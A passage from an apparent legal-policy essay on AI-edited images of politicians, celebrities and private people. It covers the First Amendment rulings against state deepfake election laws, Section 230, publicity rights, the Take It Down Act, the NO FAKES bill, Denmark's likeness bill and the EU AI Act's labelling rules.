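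Mendez cited evidence from Ayers that X's Community Notes, which users write, and Grok were already checking claims on a large scale. Grok now looks like a poor example, since most chatbots failed to spot AI-generated pictures in the Brennan Center's tests. Community Notes may work better, but only if someone writes one before many voters have seen the picture.

### How a label can ruin a joke

AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a statement that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez concluded that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". Deadpan humour depends on the audience gradually realising that something is wrong, which a notice prevents. A still photograph has even less room for a notice, because the notice and the joke must share a single frame.

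California suggested dropping the size requirement. Mendez objected that the state would still single out satire for a label, although fakes meant to deceive are arguably more harmful. He did not decide whether a small label on every realistic fake would be lawful, but he would have applied strict scrutiny to it too.

The court also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might win over some voters and repel others, so a satirist could not predict whether it would "harm" the candidate. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. The final order uses sweeping language, but it protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement of AB 2839.

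### Section 230 and the platforms

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. According to Cahill (2026), the law firm's appeal brief for X Corp., X and the video site Rumble were clearly online services and other people had supplied the content, so the remaining question was whether AB 2655 treated the two services as publishers.

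The judge held that the law conflicted with Section 230 because deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's role, and adding a label is much like editing. The law's third requirement, a system for reporting deceptive posts, depended on the other two. It also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects companies that provide tools for restricting objectionable material.

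Mendez was also concerned that platforms would remove too much, because they could be sued for leaving up a fake but would face no penalty for removing a joke. Platforms would also have had to know who was a candidate. Cahill counts at least 866 for California's 2026 elections, but 539 of them are county and city clerks, whom few voters or image models would recognise.

California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, but it also appealed. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The companies and creators responded in March, and Kohls's lawyers list no decision since then. Mendez relied on Section 230, so he did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

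Section 230 may give less protection to an image generator than to X as a host. When ChatGPT edits a photograph, OpenAI's own model generates the result, so a state could argue that OpenAI partly created the image. Mendez had no reason to consider this argument, because AB 2655 dealt with posts.

### The challenges in Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a realistic fake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Since 2024, a candidate who breaks it can lose their nomination or office. Unlike AB 2839, the law has no exception for satire. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video.

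The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled against Kohls and Franson on February 9, 2026. Colloton (2026) explained for the court that a reasonable person would not mistake a video labelled as parody for a record of real events, so Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the law. He faced no threat of prosecution and so had no right to sue. Franson's unlabelled repost was arguably illegal, so she could sue. But the court refused to suspend the law while her case continued, because she had waited more than 16 months to ask and had voted for the law.

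The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and the court later refused to rehear the appeal. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page the lawyers have since updated, reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar case brought by X Corp.

X Corp.'s challenge to Minnesota's political deepfake law has not produced a ruling on free speech either. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected its Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it risked prosecution (Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*). She did not address its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota asked her to dismiss the new version for much the same reason (Rothauser,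 2026, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

Two other states have lost on First Amendment grounds. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Hawaii's law in a case brought by the Babylon Bee (Bloomberg Government, *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, 2026). Like Mendez, she found that the law discriminated by content and speaker. In September, Judge Susan Watters sided with a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

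### What the states get right

The states have a stronger argument than these results suggest. One of the most followed people on X reposted the Harris video without its parody label on the day it appeared. Kohls's own lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), stress in their petition for a rehearing that the title containing the label does not appear in the video itself. An edited photograph can lose its caption just as easily, because anyone can save or screenshot the picture and post it alone.

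Realistic fakes can also fool people who follow politics closely. In the Minnesota case, the Eighth Circuit cited evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had considered the Harris video realistic, despite its absurd script. A fake photograph of an arrest has no script, so viewers have far fewer clues that it is fake.

Timing is an even bigger problem, because most of the alternatives Mendez suggested work only after publication. If a fake picture of a candidate's arrest appears the night before an election, many people may vote before they see a denial, and a defamation award two years later cannot change the result. California's expert described political deepfakes as "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for governments to counteract.

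It is much less clear how often such fakes change votes. Christopher Lucas, an expert for the plaintiffs in California, reviewed studies in which deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and trust compared with false text. California's expert conceded that research on deepfakes' effects is limited. But an average effect across many participants is weak evidence of what one well-timed fake could do in a close race. In Minnesota, the court excluded a declaration by the state's expert Jeff Hancock, who had used ChatGPT and cited a journal article that did not exist.

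Supporters of these laws also doubt that labels do much harm to satire. Danny de Gracia, a political scientist in Hawaii, argued that lifelike pictures change the context of satire and that the Babylon Bee "won't be seriously inconvenienced" by labelling them. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes him alongside Park's view that a compelled disclaimer would alter the message. De Gracia is right that a small mark in the corner would spoil few photo jokes, and it would survive a repost better than a caption. However, anyone who wants to deceive people can crop it out, so honest satirists would bear most of the burden.

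### Whether parody needs photorealism

Hustler's parody needed to look like a Campari advertisement because it was mocking that kind of advertisement as well as Falwell. Some satirical photo edits also need to look realistic. A voter who wants to mock a senator's staged visit to a farm, for example, may want a picture of the senator shaking hands with a scarecrow that looks as glossy as the photos from the visit. The realistic style is part of the joke, and viewers can tell from the scarecrow that the picture is satire.

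The plain picture of the senator in handcuffs contains no such clue. It can express the opinion that the senator belongs in prison, but a cartoon can do so equally well. The photorealistic version mostly adds the impression that the arrest took place. A tool that blocks photorealism here therefore removes much of the potential for deception while preserving most of the criticism.

This test has limits, because people miss even obvious absurdity. The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before labelling it satire. Some good satire is also meant to be believed briefly. A tool that allows photorealism only when the joke is unmistakable will block some clever jokes.

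### What a filter can learn from a photo and a sentence

The Minnesota ruling shows why an editing tool cannot reliably separate parody from deceit. The court treated the same Harris video as lawful parody when Kohls posted it and as a possible crime when Franson did. The difference was the label, which a person adds after using the tool.

Even someone who can see the label may struggle to decide whether the law covers a video. California's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video, despite having seen the whole video, its title and its history.

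Even a perfect detector of AI alterations would miss some misleading media. During the 2024 campaign, an account supporting Harris posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that Republicans were sometimes anti-union. According to Cahill, the clip ended just before Vance exempted himself and Trump. His words were real, but the cut changed their meaning. Cropping a photograph can also mislead, for example by removing the person a senator was shouting at, and photo-editing tools are unlikely to block such a crop.

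A filter can still make a rougher judgement about what a stranger would believe on seeing the picture without a caption. It could allow a picture of a senator riding a dragon, but offer a drawing instead of a realistic arrest scene or a forged news photograph. It would not need to infer the user's motive, though it will sometimes misjudge what strangers find plausible. It could apply the same test to a private individual, such as a neighbour, which matters because viewers know less about that person and have less reason to doubt the picture.

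### Why a company may refuse what a state may not ban

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not require OpenAI or Google to produce an image, just as it does not require a newspaper to print a reader's cartoon. A developer may ban every picture of a senator, including those that *Hustler* would protect, and users have no First Amendment claim against it. A law forcing the developer to produce such pictures might itself violate the First Amendment, because companies also have speech rights.

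Rumble's position in the California case depends on this distinction. It argues that the state may not make it police political speech, but its own terms reserve an "absolute right" to remove anything for any reason. These positions are consistent because Rumble wants to make the decision itself. The distinction no longer holds if officials threaten a company to make it refuse. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech.

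States also have more freedom to regulate speech that is sexual abuse. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a separate law against AI tools that turn real people's photographs into sexual images, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. It applies to the makers of tools such as Grok, and Musk's xAI sued to block it. A federal judge let the law remain in force during the lawsuit, citing the public interest and the company's delay in suing, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The ruling did not settle the free speech question, but the ban doesn't depend on harm to anyone's electoral prospects, and it protects private individuals as well as public figures.

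The legal distinction leaves a practical concern about refusals. If most people edit photographs with a handful of tools, and all of those tools refuse requests to mock politicians, voters lose much of an accessible form of satire even though no legislature has banned it. No court reviews the companies' rules, and users can't vote out the people who write them. Companies also have the incentive that worried Mendez, because a fake that fools voters brings them more bad publicity than a refused joke, which few people notice.

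The usual reply is that voters have other ways to satirize politicians. They can draw a cartoon, write a joke, use conventional editing software or switch to a more permissive tool. Political satire thrived for centuries before image generators, and one company's refusal, unlike a criminal law, applies only to that company's tools. Competition also matters, since ChatGPT began depicting politicians in 2025 after years of refusing, and xAI has often allowed what its rivals would not.

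That reply is convincing when a single tool refuses, or when a tool offers a cartoon instead of a photorealistic fake. It is less convincing if the leading developers all adopt the same ban on depicting politicians, because other ways of making the picture require skill, money or time that many voters lack. Such a ban would mainly affect people who have an idea for a picture but cannot draw, and would have little effect on professional cartoonists.

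## Likeness laws and what they offer after an edited photo is published

In autumn 2026, accounts on X posted what seemed to be new paparazzi photographs of celebrities with startling bodies or unexpected partners. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found the originals and showed that many of the images were real photographs altered with AI.

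On November 2, an account called Prince Uk posted two pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin and blamed a divorce. A week later, it posted pictures of Cyrus looking much larger, with her face in place of Lena Dunham's in a paparazzi shot. Another account replaced the singer Billie Eilish's water bottle with a cigarette. Other edits gave the model Kendall Jenner a pregnant belly and a bottle of liquor, turned Cyrus's fiancé into a "mystery woman" wearing the same clothes, and showed Beyoncé's 14-year-old daughter smoking.

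Some accounts edited photos of male stars to remove their shirts. An edit of the singer Harry Styles kept his tattoos, which may have made it more believable, according to Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026). 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes a related trend of users making real photographs of celebrities slightly more revealing without adding nudity. Nudity filters can easily miss these edits, and viewers are more likely to believe them than a fake sex scene. Some of the pictures had xAI's Grok watermark.

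The motive seems to be money. The accounts tend to be verified, so X may pay them when their posts attract enough views. Many appear to be run from Africa, often Nigeria, which would make their owners hard to sue in an American court.

Suppose the neighbour is seeking custody of a child, and someone photographs them leaving a café, changes their coffee cup into a bottle of vodka and posts the picture in a local Facebook group. The edit is much like the one of Jenner. Far fewer people will see it, but they may include the other parent.

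Photo agencies and news sites had published the original pictures of the celebrities, so a reporter could put them beside the fakes. This advantage does not depend on likeness law. The neighbour lacks it because nobody has published the original picture, and the only copy may be on the phone of the person who altered it.

Fame doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Several news outlets mistook a verified fan account for the actress Mia Goth's own, so they reported a fake selfie of her in a T-shirt mocking her ex-husband as genuine. Fear reports in *A fake Mia Goth selfie fooled the internet* that Goth's spokesperson blamed Instagram for verifying the account.

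### The right of publicity and its exceptions

No federal law in the United States gives people general control over their name, image or likeness. Mondaq's *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes* explains that people have to combine state publicity laws with claims such as unfair competition or breach of contract.

California's publicity statute, one of the best known, lets both public figures and private individuals sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness on goods or in advertising without permission. It sets minimum damages of $750 for people who can't prove a larger loss. The statute exempts political campaigns and reporting on news, public affairs and sports. A magazine can therefore print a genuine paparazzi photograph without the star's permission, even though the picture helps to sell the magazine.

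In *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court held that the exemption does not cover a false story published with actual malice. The actor Clint Eastwood had sued the National Enquirer over a cover story about a love triangle that he said was false.

In 1997, Los Angeles Magazine took a still of Dustin Hoffman from the film *Tootsie* and digitally put his head on a model's body in a designer gown and high heels. Hoffman won $3 million at trial. A federal appeals court overturned the award in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001) because the picture was part of an article, not an advertisement, and Hoffman had not proved that the magazine meant to deceive its readers. The accounts that altered Cyrus's photographs would have trouble using this defence because their captions presented the pictures as real.

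Artists have a separate defence if they transform a likeness into something new. The leading case is *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy team whose members had died, and the company that owned the rights to their likenesses sued him. The California Supreme Court asked whether the likeness was raw material for an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In close cases, judges could also ask whether the work's value came mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait that sold because of the Stooges' fame. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's portraits of celebrities might pass the test, since they could be read as comments on celebrity itself.

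A picture of a senator riding a dragon would probably pass the court's test too. The altered photographs on X are harder to classify. Each edit adds something to the original, but the addition is false, and people look at the result because the person in it is famous. The court developed the test for a dispute about merchandise, so the test gives little guidance on pictures that people mistake for news.

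The right of publicity is a poor remedy for the neighbour because the picture of the vodka bottle does not advertise anything, and $750 would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. A weak claim is also risky to bring, since the winner of a case under California's statute can recover legal fees from the loser. Defamation suits the facts better, and the neighbour, as a private individual, would not have to prove actual malice.

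Copyright can sometimes help more than either. The copyright in a paparazzi shot normally belongs to the photographer or an agency, so Cyrus would depend on them to demand removal. People who take selfies usually own the copyright and could send a platform a takedown notice if someone posted an altered version. The neighbour has no such claim here because someone else took the picture.

Celebrities are also turning to trademarks. In June 2026 the singer Lionel Richie applied to register four recordings of famous lines from his songs, following similar moves by Taylor Swift and the actor Matthew McConaughey. An applicant has to show that the public recognises the sound or image as a sign of who is selling something, which is not true of a private individual's face.

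### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) offers a faster remedy, but only for intimate images. It makes publishing some of them a crime and requires platforms to remove them on request.

To convict someone of publishing an AI-made intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person published it knowingly and without the subject's consent, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. A reasonable viewer must be unable to tell the image from an authentic one. The subject must not have voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and what it shows must not be "a matter of public concern". The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors it is three years, and the public concern limit does not apply.

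The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* links the phrase "public concern" to First Amendment law. The Supreme Court has applied the phrase to speech about political or social issues and to subjects of legitimate news interest. An authentic bedroom photograph of a senator with a lobbyist might qualify because it could be evidence of corruption. A fake photograph would not be such evidence, though a defendant could argue that the alleged affair was already in the news.

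Under the Act's removal duty, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The subject must sign the request, identify the image, briefly explain why they believe it is nonconsensual and give contact details. This part of the Act does not mention public concern, so a platform has no stated ground for keeping an intimate image up because it is newsworthy. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

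Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images do serious harm, especially to women, but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The removal rules partly support that criticism, because a platform risks much more by keeping a picture than by deleting it, and the Act gives the person who posted it no way to object. The risk to political speech is small when the picture is a sexual fake, since the political message rarely depends on the nudity. The risk is greater if people use the removal procedure against pictures that aren't intimate.

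The duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, immediately sent warning letters to several platforms, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). If an image is still up after 48 hours, people can report the platform to the FTC, as the agency explains in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). The neighbour could do all this without a lawyer. But the Act contains no express right to sue, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, so anyone who wants compensation must seek it under another law.

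It would not have helped with the photographs at the start of this section. According to the *National Law Review* article, even an ordinary swimsuit photo is unlikely to qualify as intimate. The invented pregnancy, the man's bare chest and the bottle of vodka in those photographs are even less likely to qualify.

### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* comes closest of any bill to covering altered photographs, but it is not yet law. According to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate.

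The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person. Either the person must not have appeared in the original, or someone must have materially altered the "fundamental character" of the version in which they appeared. Cyrus's face on Dunham's body clearly fits, because Cyrus was never in that photograph. The fake kiss probably fits too. It is less certain that slightly slimming someone's waist changes a picture's fundamental character, so the bill may not cover the subtlest edits.

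The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, if they kept using the likeness publicly. This favours famous families, because few others would have any public use to show.

Liability would begin when someone makes a replica available to the public, so a user who edited a photo of the neighbour and kept it private would not break the law. The bill also largely protects companies that make editing tools. They would be liable only if the product was primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. A general photo editor such as ChatGPT or Gemini should be protected. A company whose tool posts the edited picture, as Grok did on X, may be less protected, since the bill doesn't clearly extend the protection for supplying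 a tool to publishing the pictures it produces.

News, public affairs and sports reporting is exempt if the replica is relevant to the subject, and so is "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". An article that printed the fake Cyrus pictures to expose them should qualify. Documentaries and biographical works may use replicas too, unless they give the false impression that the footage is authentic. None of these exemptions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct.

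Labelling the altered Jenner photograph "made with AI" would not be a defence, and an account that posted it could still be liable. The label might help if the picture was a joke and the account was relying on the parody exemption.

In one respect the bill would treat unknown people worse than famous ones. It excuses publishing a replica that resembles a real person purely by coincidence, if that person has not achieved public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. If someone posted an AI-invented picture of a criminal suspect that happened to look like their neighbour, the neighbour would probably have no claim, though a film star in the same position might. The exception is understandable, because any realistic invented face will resemble somebody, but the neighbour could lose a job over the picture even if their likeness has no commercial value.

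### Denmark's bill

Denmark's parliament has not yet passed the law that is often described as having given citizens copyright in their own faces. The government proposed it in June 2025 and expected it to take effect on March 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self*. A general election took place before that date. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, introduced a new bill, L 49, on October 8, and parliament held its first reading on October 22. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* reports that the government wants it to take effect in January 2027.

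L 49 would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance, voice or movements without consent. It would protect everyone, including foreigners, until 50 years after death. As in the American bill, making the picture in private would remain legal. A victim could seek compensation and a court order for removal, but the bill creates no new criminal penalty for violating the ban.

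The person who published the imitation would have to show that the subject had consented. This would help the neighbour, who would otherwise have to prove that they had not consented.

The bill exempts caricature, parody, satire and criticism of power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could specifically cause serious danger to other people's rights or essential interests, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*. A realistic picture of a candidate under arrest might or might not be exempt. Its maker could call it criticism of power, and the candidate could reply that losing an election over an invented crime is a serious injury.

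The European Commission had doubts about the earlier draft and sent comments on February 3, 2026 (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). According to COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, one doubt was that the draft required a likelihood of confusion, so a poster might escape it by labelling the picture as AI. The American bill avoids that problem because, under it, a label is not a defence. If L 49 keeps the requirement, the subject of a cruel but labelled fake could have no claim.

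### Labels under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI generated or altered them. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, they must still disclose this but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a magazine could credit the AI tool beside a photorealistic picture of a minister on a throne instead of printing a warning across the minister's face.

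Article 50 does not give the person in the picture a right to remove it. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. An account that earns money from fake paparazzi shots would have difficulty claiming that exemption, but a former partner who posts one fake of the neighbour out of spite could probably rely on it. The rule is therefore more likely to apply to the fake of the star.

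Someone trying to pass off a picture as genuine has good reason to ignore the duty. Marks that the tool adds automatically are more promising, and the Act requires those too. AI companies had until December 2026 to start marking generated pictures, for example with watermarks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Verbot für sexualisierte Deepfake-KI bekommt grünes Licht* (2026). Such a mark could help the neighbour prove to a family court that the vodka bottle was fake, if someone checked for it.

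The table compares how these laws would treat a realistic fake that shows the star or the neighbour drinking.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the fake | News and satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| State right of publicity | In force in many states | Usually none, unless the picture sells something | Exempts news and transformative work |
| Take It Down Act | In force | None, because the picture is not intimate | Public concern limits the crime but not the removal duty |
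| NO FAKES | Senate bill | Probably removal and damages | Exempt, unless sexually explicit |
| Denmark's L 49 | Bill before parliament | Removal and possible compensation | Satire exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2 | A label, if the poster is not acting privately | Lighter label for evident satire |

### How much control a public figure should have

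Supporters of likeness rights make several arguments, which don't all protect the same people, though the argument from dignity covers everyone. *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes* (Fleck, 2025) quotes Luca Schirru, an intellectual property lawyer who wants the law to deal with deepfakes through personality rights, which protect a person's honour and intimacy and can't be sold. Schirru and the copyright expert Alice Lana worry that copyright, which can be sold, would turn faces into goods. An unknown actor, for example, might sign away the rights to their face for a small fee. NO FAKES partly addresses this by banning outright transfers of the right during a person's lifetime and limiting most licences to ten years.

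The livelihood argument applies mainly to performers. Stampe's predecessor, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, warned that unrestricted imitation would take away artists' income. This is a good reason to stop a company from replacing a singer with a copy, but it does little to explain why the neighbour should have the same right.

Consent is the broadest ground. Ask Hesby Holm, who runs the Danish organisation Digital Accountability, told Fleck that the internet's core principle should be consent instead of sharing. Taken literally, that would forbid sharing even flattering or harmless pictures of people without their consent, whether the pictures are real or fake.

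Those who stress newsworthiness reply that public figures have never had such control. The paparazzi who took the original pictures of Cyrus did not need her permission, and a politician who could veto unwelcome photographs would be much harder to hold to account. By contrast, Engel-Schmidt told reporters that deepfakes of politicians "will undermine our democracy" if the politicians can't have them removed (TRT World, *Denmark eyes new law to ban AI deepfakes imitating citizens without consent*). A right to have every deepfake of a politician removed would also remove satire, so whether the law can protect politicians without suppressing satire depends almost entirely on how well the exemption works.

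Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, illustrates both concerns. Fakes have shown her in underwear, which no plausible theory of newsworthiness requires her to tolerate. She has also applied to register a four-second recording of her voice as an EU trademark. *Biometric Update* warns that a leader could use such a trademark to block legitimate satire, although Italian media say registration would not automatically prevent AI imitations.

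The newsworthiness argument is weak for the altered paparazzi pictures. A real photograph of a singer who looks ill may be intrusive, but it is evidence that the singer looked that way. The altered version provides no such evidence and misleads readers who want news about Cyrus. The law can let her object to it without restricting the original photograph.

Politicians present a harder case. Suppose a voter edits a genuine photograph to make an 80-year-old senator look much frailer, to argue that the senator is too old for office. The senator's health is a legitimate public question, and the edit exaggerates much as a newspaper caricature does. But the exaggeration in a caricature is obvious, while the edited photograph looks like real medical evidence. As with the handcuffs, a drawing could make the same point without misleading anyone. A law that protects the drawing and lets the senator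 object to the realistic edit seems a fair compromise, though courts would have to decide which images are realistic enough to be treated as photographs.

### Using these rights without a lawyer

NO FAKES and the Danish bill both cover the neighbour, but it is less certain that the neighbour could use them. Danish experts told Fleck that takedown requests to large platforms rarely work, and Hesby Holm said that artists had been more successful than ordinary citizens at getting infringing material removed.

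Complaining to platforms has been difficult partly because there has been no specific rule to cite. Maria Fredenslund, who directs the Danish Rights Alliance, an organisation for the creative industries, told *TRT World* that platforms would ask which regulation a complaint relied on, and that the alliance could not name one. A statute would give everyone a rule to cite, but it would not give a private individual, such as a neighbour, an organisation that knows how to complain.

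The procedure in the American bill shows where a lawyer would matter:

1. The neighbour finds the picture and tells the platform exactly where it is.
2. The neighbour signs a statement that the replica is unauthorised and that the exemptions for news, satire and so on do not apply.
3. The platform removes the picture as soon as it feasibly can and, if it is mainly a site for user uploads, blocks later copies that match its digital fingerprint.
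4. The poster may send a counter-notice. The platform can then restore the picture after 14 days unless the neighbour sues.

The second step requires a legal judgement. Under the bill, someone who gets it wrong after failing to consider the exemptions in good faith has made a knowing misrepresentation, for which the penalty is at least $25,000. A talent agency's lawyers can assess that risk in an hour, but the neighbour may not know it exists. The fourth step could require filing a federal lawsuit within about two weeks, which is routine for a film star's lawyers but daunting for most other people.

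The bill does offer victims some help. A winning plaintiff would recover legal fees and at least $5,000 from an individual who posted the picture. A victim could also get a subpoena to make the platform identify an anonymous poster. The neighbour might have an easier case than Cyrus, because a spiteful former partner lives nearby at a known address, while a subpoena to identify Prince Uk might produce only the email address of someone in another country.

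Anonymous posters are also unlikely to send a counter-notice, because it requires a signature witnessed in person by a notary and a statement under penalty of perjury. Removed pictures are therefore likely to stay down. But a satirist with a good defence must meet the same requirements, while the person who demanded the removal can sign electronically. A senator's office could send a notice in minutes, and a voter who had made a joke might give up rather than find a notary. The penalty for false notices is meant to discourage such misuse.

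Even a fast removal takes down only the reported picture. Prince Uk posted a picture of Cyrus with a fake body on November 2 and another with a completely different fake body on November 9. A digital fingerprint of the first picture would not have matched the second, so her representatives would have had to start again, though they could at least pay someone to keep looking for new pictures.

### Searching for a face, and Google's advertising rule

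Platforms have begun to do some of that searching for well-known people. On November 20, 2026, TikTok announced that it was launching a tool globally to help politicians and users with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their likeness without consent. The company is introducing the tool gradually and presents it as protection for elections due in 2027 in countries including Italy, France and Greece, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*. YouTube's likeness detection does a similar job for video creators.

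Both tools help people who already have an audience. Starting with them is reasonable because fakes of politicians can mislead large numbers of voters, and a short list of faces produces fewer false matches than a long one. But the neighbour, who has no staff to watch for fakes, must rely on a friend happening to see the picture.

A match also doesn't show whether a picture is a hoax or a joke. A tool that finds every AI image of a minister will find the satire too, and the minister's office can report all of it. TikTok's reviewers would then have to separate parody from deception, which judges have found difficult even though they usually have more information.

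Google does not allow ads that use AI to impersonate public figures, even if the ads disclose that AI made or edited them. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google added this wording to clarify an existing policy and did not change its enforcement. For election ads, by contrast, Google requires disclosure of realistic AI content. The stricter treatment of impersonation makes sense because viewers may trust a celebrity's fake endorsement despite small print about AI.

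The rule applies to advertisements, so it would not cover the fake paparazzi shots, which earn money as ordinary posts. The clarification also mentions only public figures, but scammers can profit from using less famous people's faces, as they did with Neal Shah's in the supplement ads on Meta's platforms. Someone known only to patients at one clinic could be as persuasive to those patients as a public figure, and might have to rely on Google's more general rules against misleading ads.
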